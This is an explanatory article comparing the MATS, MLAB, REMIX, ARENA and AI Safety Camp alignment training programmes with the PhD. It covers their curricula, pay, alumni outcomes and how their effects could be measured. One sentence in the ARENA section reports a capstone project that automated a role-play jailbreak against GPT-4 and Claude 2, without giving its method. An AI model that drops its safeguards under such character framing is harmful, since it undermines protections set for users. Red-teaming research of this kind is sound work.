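# Training Alignment Researchers Outside Universities: MATS, MLAB, REMIX, AI Safety Camp and ARENA Compared with the PhD

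## How do these programmes train researchers, and how does a PhD differ?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes evaluation, security and governance. Most sciences train their researchers in graduate school, but around 2020 a student who wanted to work on alignment had few professors to choose from. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who work at Redwood Research, a Berkeley alignment nonprofit, discuss those years in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Shlegeris recalls that graduate students who feared an AI takeover tended to have advisors who did not share the fear or had not thought hard about the arguments. Students who expected powerful AI within ten years also had reason to hesitate before spending about five years on a degree.

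Since 2018, donors have paid for shorter routes into alignment research than the PhD. The five discussed here, none of which awards a degree, are MATS, Redwood's MLAB and REMIX, ARENA, and AI Safety Camp.

A typical machine learning PhD takes about five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain. An advisor, normally a professor with a research group, takes the student on, agrees research topics with them and meets them perhaps once a week. The university or a grant covers tuition and pays a modest stipend, often in return for teaching or work on the advisor's projects. The student submits papers to conferences such as NeurIPS, where anonymous reviewers accept or reject them, and finally combines the work into a thesis, which a committee examines. A student who spends a year on a bad question can still graduate.

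### MATS: an apprenticeship

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, started in 2021 as SERI MATS, under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and ozhang, 2022) announced the second round. MATS is now an independent nonprofit, and in 2026 it expanded to three cohorts a year.

MATS is designed around the shortage of established researchers' time. Taking on a trainee means finding, paying and housing that person as well as supervising them, so MATS handles nearly everything except the supervision. It picks the mentors first and then lets each mentor pick participants. Its organisers want participants to leave with depth in one technical area, breadth across the field's research agendas, and research taste (the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and when to drop one).

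The first application form takes an hour or two. Mentors then set their own tests, some of which are demanding. One interpretability mentor asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and write up what they learned. The best 32 or so then did five weeks of paid online work, and about eight of them went on to the main programme. The organisers have written that they would rather risk turning away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because they cannot buy more mentor time.

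An admitted participant joins the mentor's group and needs a project. MATS reported that in its summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter of participants had complete freedom over their research direction, another quarter took a project from a list or had one assigned, and the rest fell somewhere between. Mentors often had only an hour or two a week for technical discussion. They kept to the project's broad direction with about half the participants and went into the details of implementation with the others.

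Halfway through the programme, each participant wrote a research plan. They had to identify the danger from AI that their project addressed, explain how the work might reduce it, and set out concrete steps. MATS alumni did most of the grading, and the grades influenced who could stay on afterwards. The plan also served as a draft grant application.

For the rest of the week, participants can turn to a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them choose between directions, get unstuck and finish. When MATS introduced this role, under the name Scholar Support, it kept the conversations confidential from anyone who evaluated participants, including mentors, because it reasoned that people hide their problems from the person who will judge them. A PhD advisor usually both supports and evaluates the student.

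The 2023 cohort finished the programme with a day of ten-minute talks to each other and local researchers. Many participants then applied for a funded extension in London or Berkeley to continue the same project.

For Autumn 2026 MATS offered ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, mainly in Berkeley and London, and added a biosecurity track and another for people who want to found organisations. Participants received a stipend of $5,000 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. In summer 2023 the stipend was $40 an hour, but it dropped to $30 after a survey found that the average alumnus would have come for about $13.50. The saving paid for roughly 18 more places.

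### MLAB: three weeks of code

Redwood Research's Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) had no research projects in its core three weeks. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure invited about 20 people to Berkeley for January 2022, with all expenses covered. Twenty-eight people took part. Redwood advertised a second run for that August and planned for about 40.

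Applicants had to be strong programmers with about a year of university applied mathematics. They filled in a form, took online tests and talked to an organiser. Participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs, five or six days a week, in addition to lectures and reading.

The first week covered PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks. Participants built ResNet, an image classifier, layer by layer, and loaded the weights of a trained model into their own code. They also wrote a small copy of PyTorch itself, focusing on backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight in a network should change. In the second week they built two language models, BERT and GPT-2, in the same way. The third week covered reinforcement learning, interpretability and methods for splitting a large model across many chips. An optional fourth week was for projects and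 questions to alignment researchers.

Several participants were surprised that the curriculum included so little about alignment. Shlegeris answered that alignment research on real models needs the same skills as understanding those models in general, so people might as well study the models directly and apply the knowledge later. He also believed that people who write one small component find out within minutes whether it works, while those trying to replicate a whole paper wait much longer, so MLAB consisted of small exercises in a fixed order.

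MLAB was modelled on App Academy, a coding bootcamp Shlegeris attended at 19, whose co-founder Ned Ruggeri helped design MLAB's curriculum. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Shlegeris learned there beside people who badly needed a new career, and he found it far more energetic than college. Someone nearby could always fix the small problems that would otherwise take an afternoon. He says about 70% of MLAB's purpose was to help people who already cared about AI safety get jobs in the field and do them better, and winning over new people was a smaller part.

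Evidence of MLAB's results is incomplete. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first run, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. That is a high yield, since about two thirds of the 28 participants were students who could not start work immediately. Participants in the second run rated their willingness to recommend it at 9.2 out of 10. In 2023, ARC Evals, the evaluation group that became METR, had three employees and two people on work trials who had come through Redwood's outreach, though that count includes people from REMIX and people who had applied to or worked at Redwood, as well as those from MLAB.

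Shlegeris thinks that many MLAB participants, "maybe the majority", now work on AI safety, and adds that a lot of them would have done so anyway. His estimate is from memory, four years later, and may be imprecise. He also remembers about 40 participants and a December 2021 start, while Redwood's own posts give 28 participants and a January start.

### REMIX: a research sprint

In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research's REMIX programme put a large group of newcomers to work on mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Redwood expected to take 30 to 50 people for at least a month each, and it paid them and covered their housing and travel. Applicants didn't need experience in interpretability, but the organisers were keen on people who had done empirical science of any kind, including economics and biology.

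The first week looked like MLAB, with pairs working through prepared exercises. On the Friday, for instance, participants replicated part of Redwood's study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The study traced which parts of the network produce the correct answer, "Bob", when the model completes a sentence such as "Bob and Alice went to the shop, and Alice gave an apple to". Participants then split into small groups to explain new behaviours. Redwood confirmed to a prospective applicant that its staff would direct the research by default, so participants did not need to bring their own ideas.

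Redwood thought a crowd of beginners could do useful work because it had a new way to test their explanations of a model, called causal scrubbing. If an explanation is right, some of the model's internal signals should not matter. The procedure replaces those signals with signals from other inputs and measures how much the model's performance suffers. Although the test can only reject an explanation, not confirm one, it gave reviewers a common standard, and serious results had to be tested this way.

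The best documented result came from two participants and a former Redwood intern. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 short sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at its predictions for the next two digits. A sensible answer is any number above 32. On average, the model put 81.7 percentage points more probability on sensible years than on impossible ones. To find the parts responsible, the researchers fed individual components a version of the sentence whose start year ended in 01 and checked whether the gap shrank. They found a few attention heads that carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and four late layers that mostly raise the probability of larger numbers.

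Then they checked the whole explanation at once. With the altered sentence going to everything outside this circuit, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. With the altered sentence going to the circuit alone, the model came to favour impossible years. This is a proper piece of research, with a hypothesis and controls, from a programme that asked for one month. (The paper appeared in May 2023, so the work may well have run on after the sprint.)

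A second paper, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automates the search for circuits of this kind. Its acknowledgements credit REMIX's support, and one of its authors, Arthur Conmy, later joined Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

Other groups did worse, or at least produced less. In 2023, anonymous critics of Redwood, citing private conversations, alleged that many REMIX projects had too little mentorship and failed predictably. Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher, held advising calls with several teams. He published a recording of one as *Mech Interp Project Advising Call* (Nanda, 2023), arguing that detailed feedback from someone more experienced is among the best ways to improve at research.

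REMIX's larger problem was that its organisers were losing faith in mechanistic interpretability. Shlegeris had already warned in the call for applications that Redwood's successes came from behaviours it had picked for being easy to explain. During the programme's week-long break, he questioned whether the field made sense and became more sceptical. Greenblatt says the pessimism had set in before REMIX began. When Redwood ran causal scrubbing on other researchers' published explanations, they scored poorly. In retrospect, Shlegeris thinks the right choice for Redwood was to "not do interpretability, basically". Redwood moved to other problems in 2023, so a second REMIX would have made little sense.

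MLAB's end is less well explained. When asked in autumn 2022 whether they would run MLAB again, Redwood's organisers said they had no concrete plans either way. Other people offered courses based on its material. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* offered a two-week course to people with no machine learning experience, and *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB to be run in Oxford* advertised another for just under ten participants.

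### ARENA: the bootcamp that lasted

The longest-lasting successor to MLAB is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, in London. In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall describe a curriculum built from MLAB's and from one by the researcher Jacob Hilton. They justify the bootcamp by arguing that a lack of hands-on engineering experience keeps people out of AI safety and that universities are far behind. Participants in the 2023 cohort reported that their undergraduate courses had not taught them about transformers, the design behind major language models.

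ARENA's seventh round ran from 5 January to 6 February 2026. About 370 people applied for 30 places, and participants lived together near the office. ARENA selects people who can program well and are likely to go into safety work rather than general AI development. It assesses them with an application form, a timed coding test and an interview.

Each week covers one subject. The first week is an optional refresher on neural networks. The following weeks cover transformers and interpretability, then reinforcement learning, then evaluations, which test what a language model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. The subjects change between rounds. In 2023 there was a chapter on training at scale, which participants rated poorly, and no chapter on evaluations.

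Participants work in pairs. At the end of each day they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to match them with the people they work best with.

Early in the transformer week, for example, the pair spends a day building a working copy of GPT-2 from an almost empty file. They write the step that turns each word fragment into a list of numbers, then the attention step, in which each position in the text draws information from earlier ones, then the layers that process the result. After writing each piece, they run a test that compares their output with that of a correct version. If the outputs differ, they look for the bug, and a teaching assistant helps if they cannot find it. Once all the tests pass, they load GPT-2's real weights into their code and use it to generate text.

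In the last week of ARENA, participants do a small capstone project of their own. In 2023, one group automated a way of getting chatbots to drop their safeguards by having them play a character, and the method worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Some of the 2026 cohort asked for more than a week. O'Rourke and McDougall saw ARENA as a step towards programmes such as MATS, where the actual research training would happen.

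### AI Safety Camp: part-time teams

AI Safety Camp, the oldest of the five programmes, has run since 2018 and is organised around teams. In early editions, participants formed teams and chose their own topics, with a mentor on call. The organisers later switched to having a more experienced person propose and lead each project, which applicants ask to join. Each participant works roughly a hundred hours, which can fit around a job or a degree. Teams meet mostly online and present their results at the end.

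AI Safety Camp says its 2024 edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, or about five to a team. Subjects ranged from mechanistic interpretability to copyright litigation. In an earlier edition, a 61-year-old novelist helped design a role-playing game about alignment.

AI Safety Camp is meant to let people find out whether research suits them by doing some. Participants in an early edition told an interviewer that they often valued what they learned about themselves more than what they learned about AI. They also wanted a finished piece of work to show employers. Mentors mattered less than the interviewer had expected. Most gave occasional advice and read the final report, while the teams made the decisions.

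All this costs very little. In 2024 the organisers, who were short of money, estimated that about $28,000 might pay for a minimal edition, in which they would help the project leaders get started and then leave them to run the projects on their own. MATS now budgets about that much in stipend and compute for one participant over ten weeks.

### Beside the PhD

A MATS participant may see a mentor about as often as a PhD student sees an advisor, but for far fewer hours in total. One or two hours a week for ten weeks comes to 10 to 20 hours, while one hour a week over a five-year PhD comes to more than 200. The bootcamps offer much more help per day than either, but the help is with exercises that already have answers.

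| | Length | Who chooses the research question | Supervision | Pay | What the person leaves with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (2026) | 10 weeks, possible extension | Mentor, participant or both | Often 1–2 hours a week from a mentor, plus a research manager | $5,000 a month, housing, meals, travel | A research project and a mentor who knows their work |
| MLAB | 3 weeks, optional fourth | Nobody: set exercises | Teaching assistants through a day of about 8 hours | Expenses only | Machine learning engineering skills |
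| REMIX | 1 month or more | Redwood staff by default | Redwood staff and team leaders; no fixed hours | Paid, with housing and travel | Interpretability experience, for some a paper |
| ARENA (2026) | 4 weeks, plus optional first week | Set exercises, then participants for the capstone | Teaching assistants through the working day | Housing | Engineering skills and a one-week project |
| AI Safety Camp | About 100 hours, part-time | Project leader | Varies by team | None in 2024 | A team project and a sense of whether research suits them |
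| PhD | 3–6 years | Student and advisor | Often about an hour a week | Stipend and tuition | Reviewed papers, a thesis and a degree |

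## What do the alumni figures show?

In advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS claimed that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded startups in the field, but it gave no method for either figure. When an audit questioned figures like these in 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS quoted a 2024 survey and said an updated analysis was coming. The 2024 survey is a better starting point than the advertisement because MATS published the number of respondents.

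### MATS's 2024 survey

MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in total. MATS reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent researchers.

So 56 respondents worked on alignment. The other 85 or so alumni did not respond. The true share could be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of them worked on alignment, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them did, though neither extreme is believable. People who have left a field are presumably less likely to answer its surveys, so the real figure was probably below the 78% found among respondents, but there is no way to tell how far below.

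"Working on alignment" also covers different situations. An independent researcher may have a year's funding and good collaborators, or may be between jobs. One respondent had spent years applying for safety positions and now found short-term grants too stressful. MATS has more detailed figures for a later group, those who stayed on for its spring 2024 extension. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but MATS found only 6% at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found employment. Five months is early, and some will have found jobs since.

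In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme. This counts posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, so it is a looser standard than a university would use. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%, but alumni also had conference and journal papers.

MATS also asked what would have happened without the programme, and 78% (by coincidence, the same figure as before) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. MATS combined these two answers, although they mean very different things. The programme brought publication forward by more than six months according to 10%, and by one to six months according to 14%. These groups must overlap with the 78%, since the three figures add up to more than 100%.

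Answers like these require respondents to guess what they would have done without the programme, which most of them had enjoyed. Marius Hobbhahn is in a good position to judge, because he co-founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which he said "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". However, 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. That may mean they valued the mentoring highly, but it also suggests they were determined enough to have found another way into the field.

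Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked up 647 current and former participants in nine programmes, 218 of them from MATS, and also estimated that around 80% were working in AI safety. This only partly confirms the figure, because Clay could only include people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have moved to another career have less reason to mention it. He also had no formal definition of AI safety work. When a reader asked how he had measured it, he said he had been "eyeballing it a bit", and he calls the result directional. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what is known about hiring in the field, sees several reasons why the real figure might be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

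### ARENA's before-and-after ratings

ARENA mainly measures how much people think they have learned. It surveys every participant before the first day and again on the last day, so it avoids MATS's problem with people who don't reply. For its eighth round, in May and June 2026, ARENA received 571 applications and took 27 people, of whom 26 finished. On a ten-point scale, participants' average rating of their own competence rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. Their confidence that they could build an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 to 7.6.

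Much of this improvement must be real, since people who have just built something are usually better at building it. But self-ratings also shift as people discover how much there is to know. ARENA tried to allow for this by asking participants at the end whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most thought so, though a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves and two said they had overestimated. A test would be more informative. ARENA already gives applicants a timed coding test and could set a comparable one on the last day.

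Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. This total adds up separate estimates for each week of the course, including 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning but only 1.3 for evaluations, which many felt they could have learned by themselves. It also assumes that they would have studied the material without the course. One participant thought the course had not saved much time but was valuable because "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

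Six of the 26 had full-time AI safety positions due to start within four months, but employers had confirmed all six offers before the course began, so ARENA can't take credit for them. Another six were in the middle of hiring processes, two of which came about because the person was at ARENA's office in London. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither person had the job yet. Eight of the 26 had arrived from AI safety work or another fellowship. ARENA may well have made all of these people better at their next job.

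### AI Safety Camp's outside assessment

AI Safety Camp paid an outside firm, Arb Research, to study its alumni. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many participants became safety researchers who would not have done so without the camp. They surveyed people from every edition and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Because this sample was small, they also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, all held online.

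Twenty-one of the 101 first published on AI after the camp, not counting the camp project and any follow-up to it. Holton and Yagudin then excluded everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. From this they estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp. Holton was 70% confident in that range.

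The survey gave a higher figure, with 4 of the 24 respondents (17%) calling the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Holton and Yagudin distrusted this figure because people with strong feelings are more likely to reply. They calculated a minimum of 1.6%, or 4 out of 249, by assuming the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply. MATS could have published the same kind of minimum for its own survey.

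Looking up alumni covers those who don't answer surveys, but it can't show why someone changed direction. As Holton and Yagudin acknowledge, anyone who applies to an AI safety camp is already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight might have become researchers without the camp.

Their cost estimate uses the same 5 to 10% and assumes 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. They put the likely cost of each new researcher between $12,000 (five researchers on the lowest budget) and $30,000 (ten on the highest), with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000. These figures exclude the participants' own time, which at about 100 hours each adds up to 10,000 hours, or 1,000 to 2,000 for each new researcher.

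Arb was also not very independent of the camp. The camp's organisers paid it $10,000, and Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp. Leech appears in the report as a typical example of the researchers the camp produces. Sam Holton, who did the main analysis, had no connection with the camp and expected to find that it had changed almost nobody's path. The report discloses nearly all of this, and its arithmetic is easy to check, so it deserves some trust despite the conflicts of interest.

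It came out in January 2024, while the organisers were asking the public for money. They had frozen $255,000 from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, in case they had to give it back. They were running the ninth edition unpaid, and other funders had turned them down. A grantmaker who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, a previous funder, explained that almost none of the new projects or their leaders had looked promising. The grantmaker still thought well of the fund's earlier grants, but considered the camp's past results a poor guide because it now relied much more on its project leaders.

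This is a good objection to using Holton and Yagudin's numbers for later camps, since the 101 people they tracked came from editions four to six. Another critic pointed out that only two of the papers on the camp's own list dated from 2022 or later, and neither was from a top conference.

Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, replied that the camp exists to give a chance to people whom more selective programmes miss, and that some of them later get into MATS. She wanted participants to judge the projects for themselves. One alumnus at Apollo Research donated €5,000 and estimated that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had been through the camp. The defenders were judging the camp by what became of its participants, not by its projects as the grantmaker had. The camp raised enough for a scaled-down tenth edition.

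Adding these programmes' successes together would count some of them twice. MATS lists Apollo among the startups its alumni founded, and AI Safety Camp's organisers count two Apollo founders among their own alumni. In Clay's data, 21.5% of people had done more than one fellowship. Nine had gone directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Kidd has said that it is hard to divide the credit.

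### Would it have happened anyway?

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes, including MATS, ARENA and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison of its participants with people who did not take part. Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

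Kidd replied that the camp had commissioned its study because it was struggling to raise money, while richer programmes had less reason to. He added that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Applicants and other donors can't check those investigations, however good they may be.

According to the auditor, a graduate's job is a gain to the field only if the graduate would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the post. Suppose a programme trains 100 people, and 80 of them work in AI safety a year later. If 60 of the 80 would have done so anyway, the programme has brought in 20 people. If employers would have filled 15 of those 20 posts with someone just as good, the field has gained five researchers, although the programme could truthfully advertise that 80% of its graduates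 work in AI safety.

Kidd's main answer is that MATS mostly takes people who might have become alignment researchers eventually and tries to get them there sooner. Suppose that, in the invented example, the 60 people who would have made it anyway each started six months early. That adds up to 30 years of extra work, which could easily be worth more than the five recruits, particularly if AI will be able to do most intellectual work within a few years. Speeding people up is a reasonable aim, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how much sooner they start. Someone who starts six months early also adds much less than six months of work if another good researcher would otherwise have held the post.

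None of the 17 programmes had published anything on who else employers might have hired, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Żurek expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, which suggests that junior posts rarely lack applicants. But when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it found that employers were extremely selective, partly because they lack senior people to supervise new staff. If an employer would rather leave a post empty than hire someone who needs a lot of help, a programme that produces an independent researcher has met a real need. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, after each hire, who else they considered and what they would have done without that candidate.

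A person may be in the wrong job even if nobody else would have filled it. Clay has argued elsewhere that the system favours researchers. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships but knew of only three for people who don't plan to do research. Yet most of the leaders he spoke to thought it was more important to recruit for other roles, such as policy, advocacy and running organisations. He also thinks employers treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, which gives researchers an advantage even when the job is managing people. Someone with long experience of hiring in the field replied that this can be sensible, because a researcher can learn to manage more easily than a manager can learn the technical background. If Clay is right, though, some of the people the programmes count as successes would be more useful in other roles.

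### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

The programmes already hold much of the information they would need to estimate their effect, because they reject most applicants and keep the applications. The auditor proposed taking the applicants a programme only just admitted and those it only just rejected, and comparing what they were doing 18 months later. Since the two groups were similar when they applied, a large difference would probably be due to the programme. The full version of this method, called regression discontinuity, uses the scores of all applicants near the cutoff to test whether later success jumps at that point.

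The auditor would count full-time work on AI safety as the main result and publications as a secondary one. Both can usually be found online, so no survey is needed. ARENA could also follow up on the eight people it selected for summer 2026 who couldn't attend.

The method works only if the ranking near the cutoff is fairly arbitrary, and it probably is. When one senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior safety researchers, the scores had often changed by a point or more out of ten. Of the two who turned out best, one was first rated "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

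Kidd was not enthusiastic about experiments on admissions. MATS's mentors are unpaid and choose their own participants, and the best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants. He also thinks that AI may match human abilities within a few years, so a weaker cohort would be a serious loss, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, which another commenter had suggested, but they mostly don't apply to a near-miss comparison, which leaves the mentors' choices alone and can use cohorts from well over 18 months ago. It can also record how long people in each group took to find their first safety job.

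If each mentor ranks applicants separately, MATS has dozens of admission cutoffs, which makes it harder to compare accepted and rejected applicants. The fairest comparison is between the last applicant a mentor accepted and the first one the same mentor rejected. Some of those rejected will have joined another programme, so the comparison would show how much better MATS is than the next best option. That is useful to know, but it is a smaller effect than that of MATS compared with no training.

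An organiser from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised a deeper objection. The organiser expects the best three people in a group of 15 to matter more than the other 12 combined, and comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth gives very little information about those three. When another commenter made a similar point, the auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, so the programme may make the most difference to applicants near the admission cutoff. That is plausible for whether someone enters the field, but less convincing for what they do once they are there. Hobbhahn might well have worked on AI safety without MATS, but by his account Apollo would not exist. Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff could help MATS decide whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but it could not settle whether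 MATS is worth running.

Cohorts are also small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme finds 20 people on each side of the line, and that 14 of those it admitted now work in AI safety, against 10 of those it rejected. The gap between 70% and 50% would be a big effect if real, but chance alone could easily produce it in groups of 20. With ten such programmes and 200 people on each side, chance would be very unlikely to produce the same gap. The programmes would have to agree on what counts as success and pool their records, and the result would apply to them as a group without showing which ones work. They would also need a legal basis for using old applications in this way. For future rounds, the auditor suggested adding a consent box to the application form.

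## When is a PhD the better training?

After MATS, the usual choices are a job on somebody else's research, independent research on a grant, or a PhD. Adam Gleave, who has a PhD and runs the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI, thinks people who want to lead research should normally choose the PhD. He argues this in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), which he wrote with Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan.

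### The case for it

Gleave's argument is specifically about research leads, a term he adapts from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah for people who come up with research ideas, throw out the weak ones and decide how to respond to results. He thinks AI safety has too few of them. Strong programmers and mathematicians have an advantage because they can test more ideas, but they still have to learn which ideas are worth testing. He estimates that this takes about five years.

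Learning to judge research ideas is slow because feedback is slow. If testing an idea takes six months, a person working alone for five years gets about ten results to learn from. An experienced advisor can often tell immediately whether an idea is promising and explain why. A student who brings one idea a week would hear more than 200 such judgements over the same five years. These judgements are only opinions, and the student could pick up the advisor's prejudices. Gleave suggests learning to predict what many good researchers would say, including other professors and older students, and eventually disagreeing with them.

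A PhD also comes with three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding, which he thinks is enough to try two or more ambitious agendas. He admits that many students waste this freedom on safe, incremental work. Because students have to get papers past reviewers, they learn to write for machine learning researchers who would never read LessWrong.

Gleave compares this with working independently or taking a job. Independent researchers usually have no mentor, and he thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Employees often learn engineering faster than PhD students do, but managers in industry labs tend to set the agenda, and many alignment nonprofits have mostly junior staff who may not be able to teach judgement. MATS provides more mentoring than Gleave's minimum, but only for about ten weeks.

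Gleave concedes that most roles in AI safety don't need a PhD, and that someone who wants to be excellent at running experiments should join a good engineering team instead. He also concedes that a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to teach them whether the result would matter for safety. He tells students to learn that from workshops, internships and time in offices where safety researchers work. MATS teaches it by making participants explain how their project would reduce a danger from AI.

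### When a PhD goes wrong

One commenter on Gleave's post thought he had missed the main objection, which is that many PhDs teach bad methods. In the commenter's view, these programs reward obscure writing, encourage fights over who owns an idea and sometimes give students a reason to commit fraud. The commenter thought that someone who can't find an honest advisor doing good work would learn more in almost any other job.

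Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisors, and suggested asking an advisor's current students hard questions before accepting an offer. But he disagreed that everything depends on the advisor, because he thinks a PhD will drill some habits into almost anyone. These include comparing a new method with a simple existing one (a baseline), repeating a training run from different random starting points, and reporting confidence intervals to show how uncertain the result is. He often finds these missing from safety research by people who have neither a PhD nor a close mentor. He has also seen plenty of students with flawed advisors become good researchers, though he grants that universities may have admitted people who would have succeeded anyway. The programmes' alumni figures may also reflect whom the programmes admitted rather than how well they trained them.

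*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a more detailed criticism by someone who left an AI safety PhD in Germany, describes feedback as one of the degree's worst features. Projects run for months or years, the supervisor may offer one meeting a week and know little about the topic, and students find out long afterwards whether anyone will publish or use the work. Gleave describes almost the opposite, but the two are discussing different kinds of feedback. A good advisor can tell a student every week whether an idea sounds promising, but it takes much longer for either the advisor or the student to find out whether it mattered.

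The former student believes that most academic papers on AI safety have no effect outside academia, partly because academics can't see which problems are urgent inside the companies building the models. They also lack the computing power to train large models and often can't examine the internals of the most advanced ones. The former student called these limits a "medium-sized deal". A university group can show that a method works on a model with about 7 billion parameters, but then must hope that someone with more computing power will try it on a bigger one. Work on interpretability, benchmarks and breaking models' safeguards is less affected, but the former student still regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power.

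A PhD can also make students miserable. They often work alone on hard problems, reviewers reject good papers for poor reasons, and another group can publish the same result first. The former student had decided before starting to reconsider at a set point, and by then was unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced the work would have an impact. Gleave doesn't dispute that PhD students often have poor mental health, but he suspects that independent researchers may be just as badly off, and thinks the uncertainty of research causes much of the trouble. That seems right, but an employee with a supportive manager and a team bears less of that uncertainty alone.

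The former student also argues for the degree on counterfactual grounds. Someone who takes a job at an AI safety organisation probably displaces another applicant who cares about safety, whereas someone who takes a PhD place may displace a person who would have worked on something else, so the field gains a researcher. This depends on the student being free to work on safety, and not all students are. Some German students, for example, join a project for which the professor already has a grant.

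### How long it takes and where graduates go

The median computing PhD awarded in the United States in 2024 took 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 7.0 years from the start of graduate school, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. These figures cover only people who finished and don't include a completion rate.

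The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, the survey for 2025, reports that among new computing PhDs from US universities, 61.7% of those whose jobs were known had gone into industry and 32.2% into academia. The departments didn't know where 578 of their 2,093 graduates had gone, about 28%.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry's share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. Industry hired about as many in both years (280 and 288), while the number hired by academia rose from 79 to 145. Some of the academic jobs will be postdocs, temporary research posts that are in effect more training. Among new computing PhDs with definite plans, the share going into a postdoc rose by 6 to 8 percentage points from 2023 to 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients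 from U.S. Universities*.

These official surveys are more complete than MATS's survey of its alumni, but none of them records who works on alignment or who becomes a research lead. They therefore can't support Gleave's claim that the PhD has the better track record for producing research leads.

Places on computer science PhDs seem to be getting harder to find. Across 63 departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, new enrolment in computer science PhDs fell by 15% in 2025, and applications have risen steeply since 2022. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) concluded that US programmes would admit more students if they had the money and the faculty to train them. Gleave himself thinks an engineering job at a leading safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

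### How much time is left?

A long degree makes little sense if AI will soon do the research. A simple model makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that a person who goes straight to work produces 1 unit of useful research a year. A PhD student produces *s* units a year for five years and *q* units a year afterwards. If human research stays useful for *T* years in total, and *T* is more than five, direct work yields *T* units and the PhD route yields 5*s* + *q*(*T* − 5). As long as *q* is greater than 1, the PhD route produces more when

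*T* > 5(*q* − *s*) / (*q* − 1).

The value of 3 for *q* comes from a commenter on Gleave's post, who thought it plausible that a PhD could triple the quality of someone's research. If the student produces nothing useful while studying, the PhD needs 7.5 years to come out ahead. If the student works at half the rate of an employee (*s* = 0.5), it needs 6.25 years.

The second assumption is more realistic for someone whose PhD is about alignment. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, pointed out that a PhD is closer to an entry-level research job than to more years of school. Lawsen's examples were Alex Turner's thesis and a paper that Collin Burns published in the second year of his PhD.

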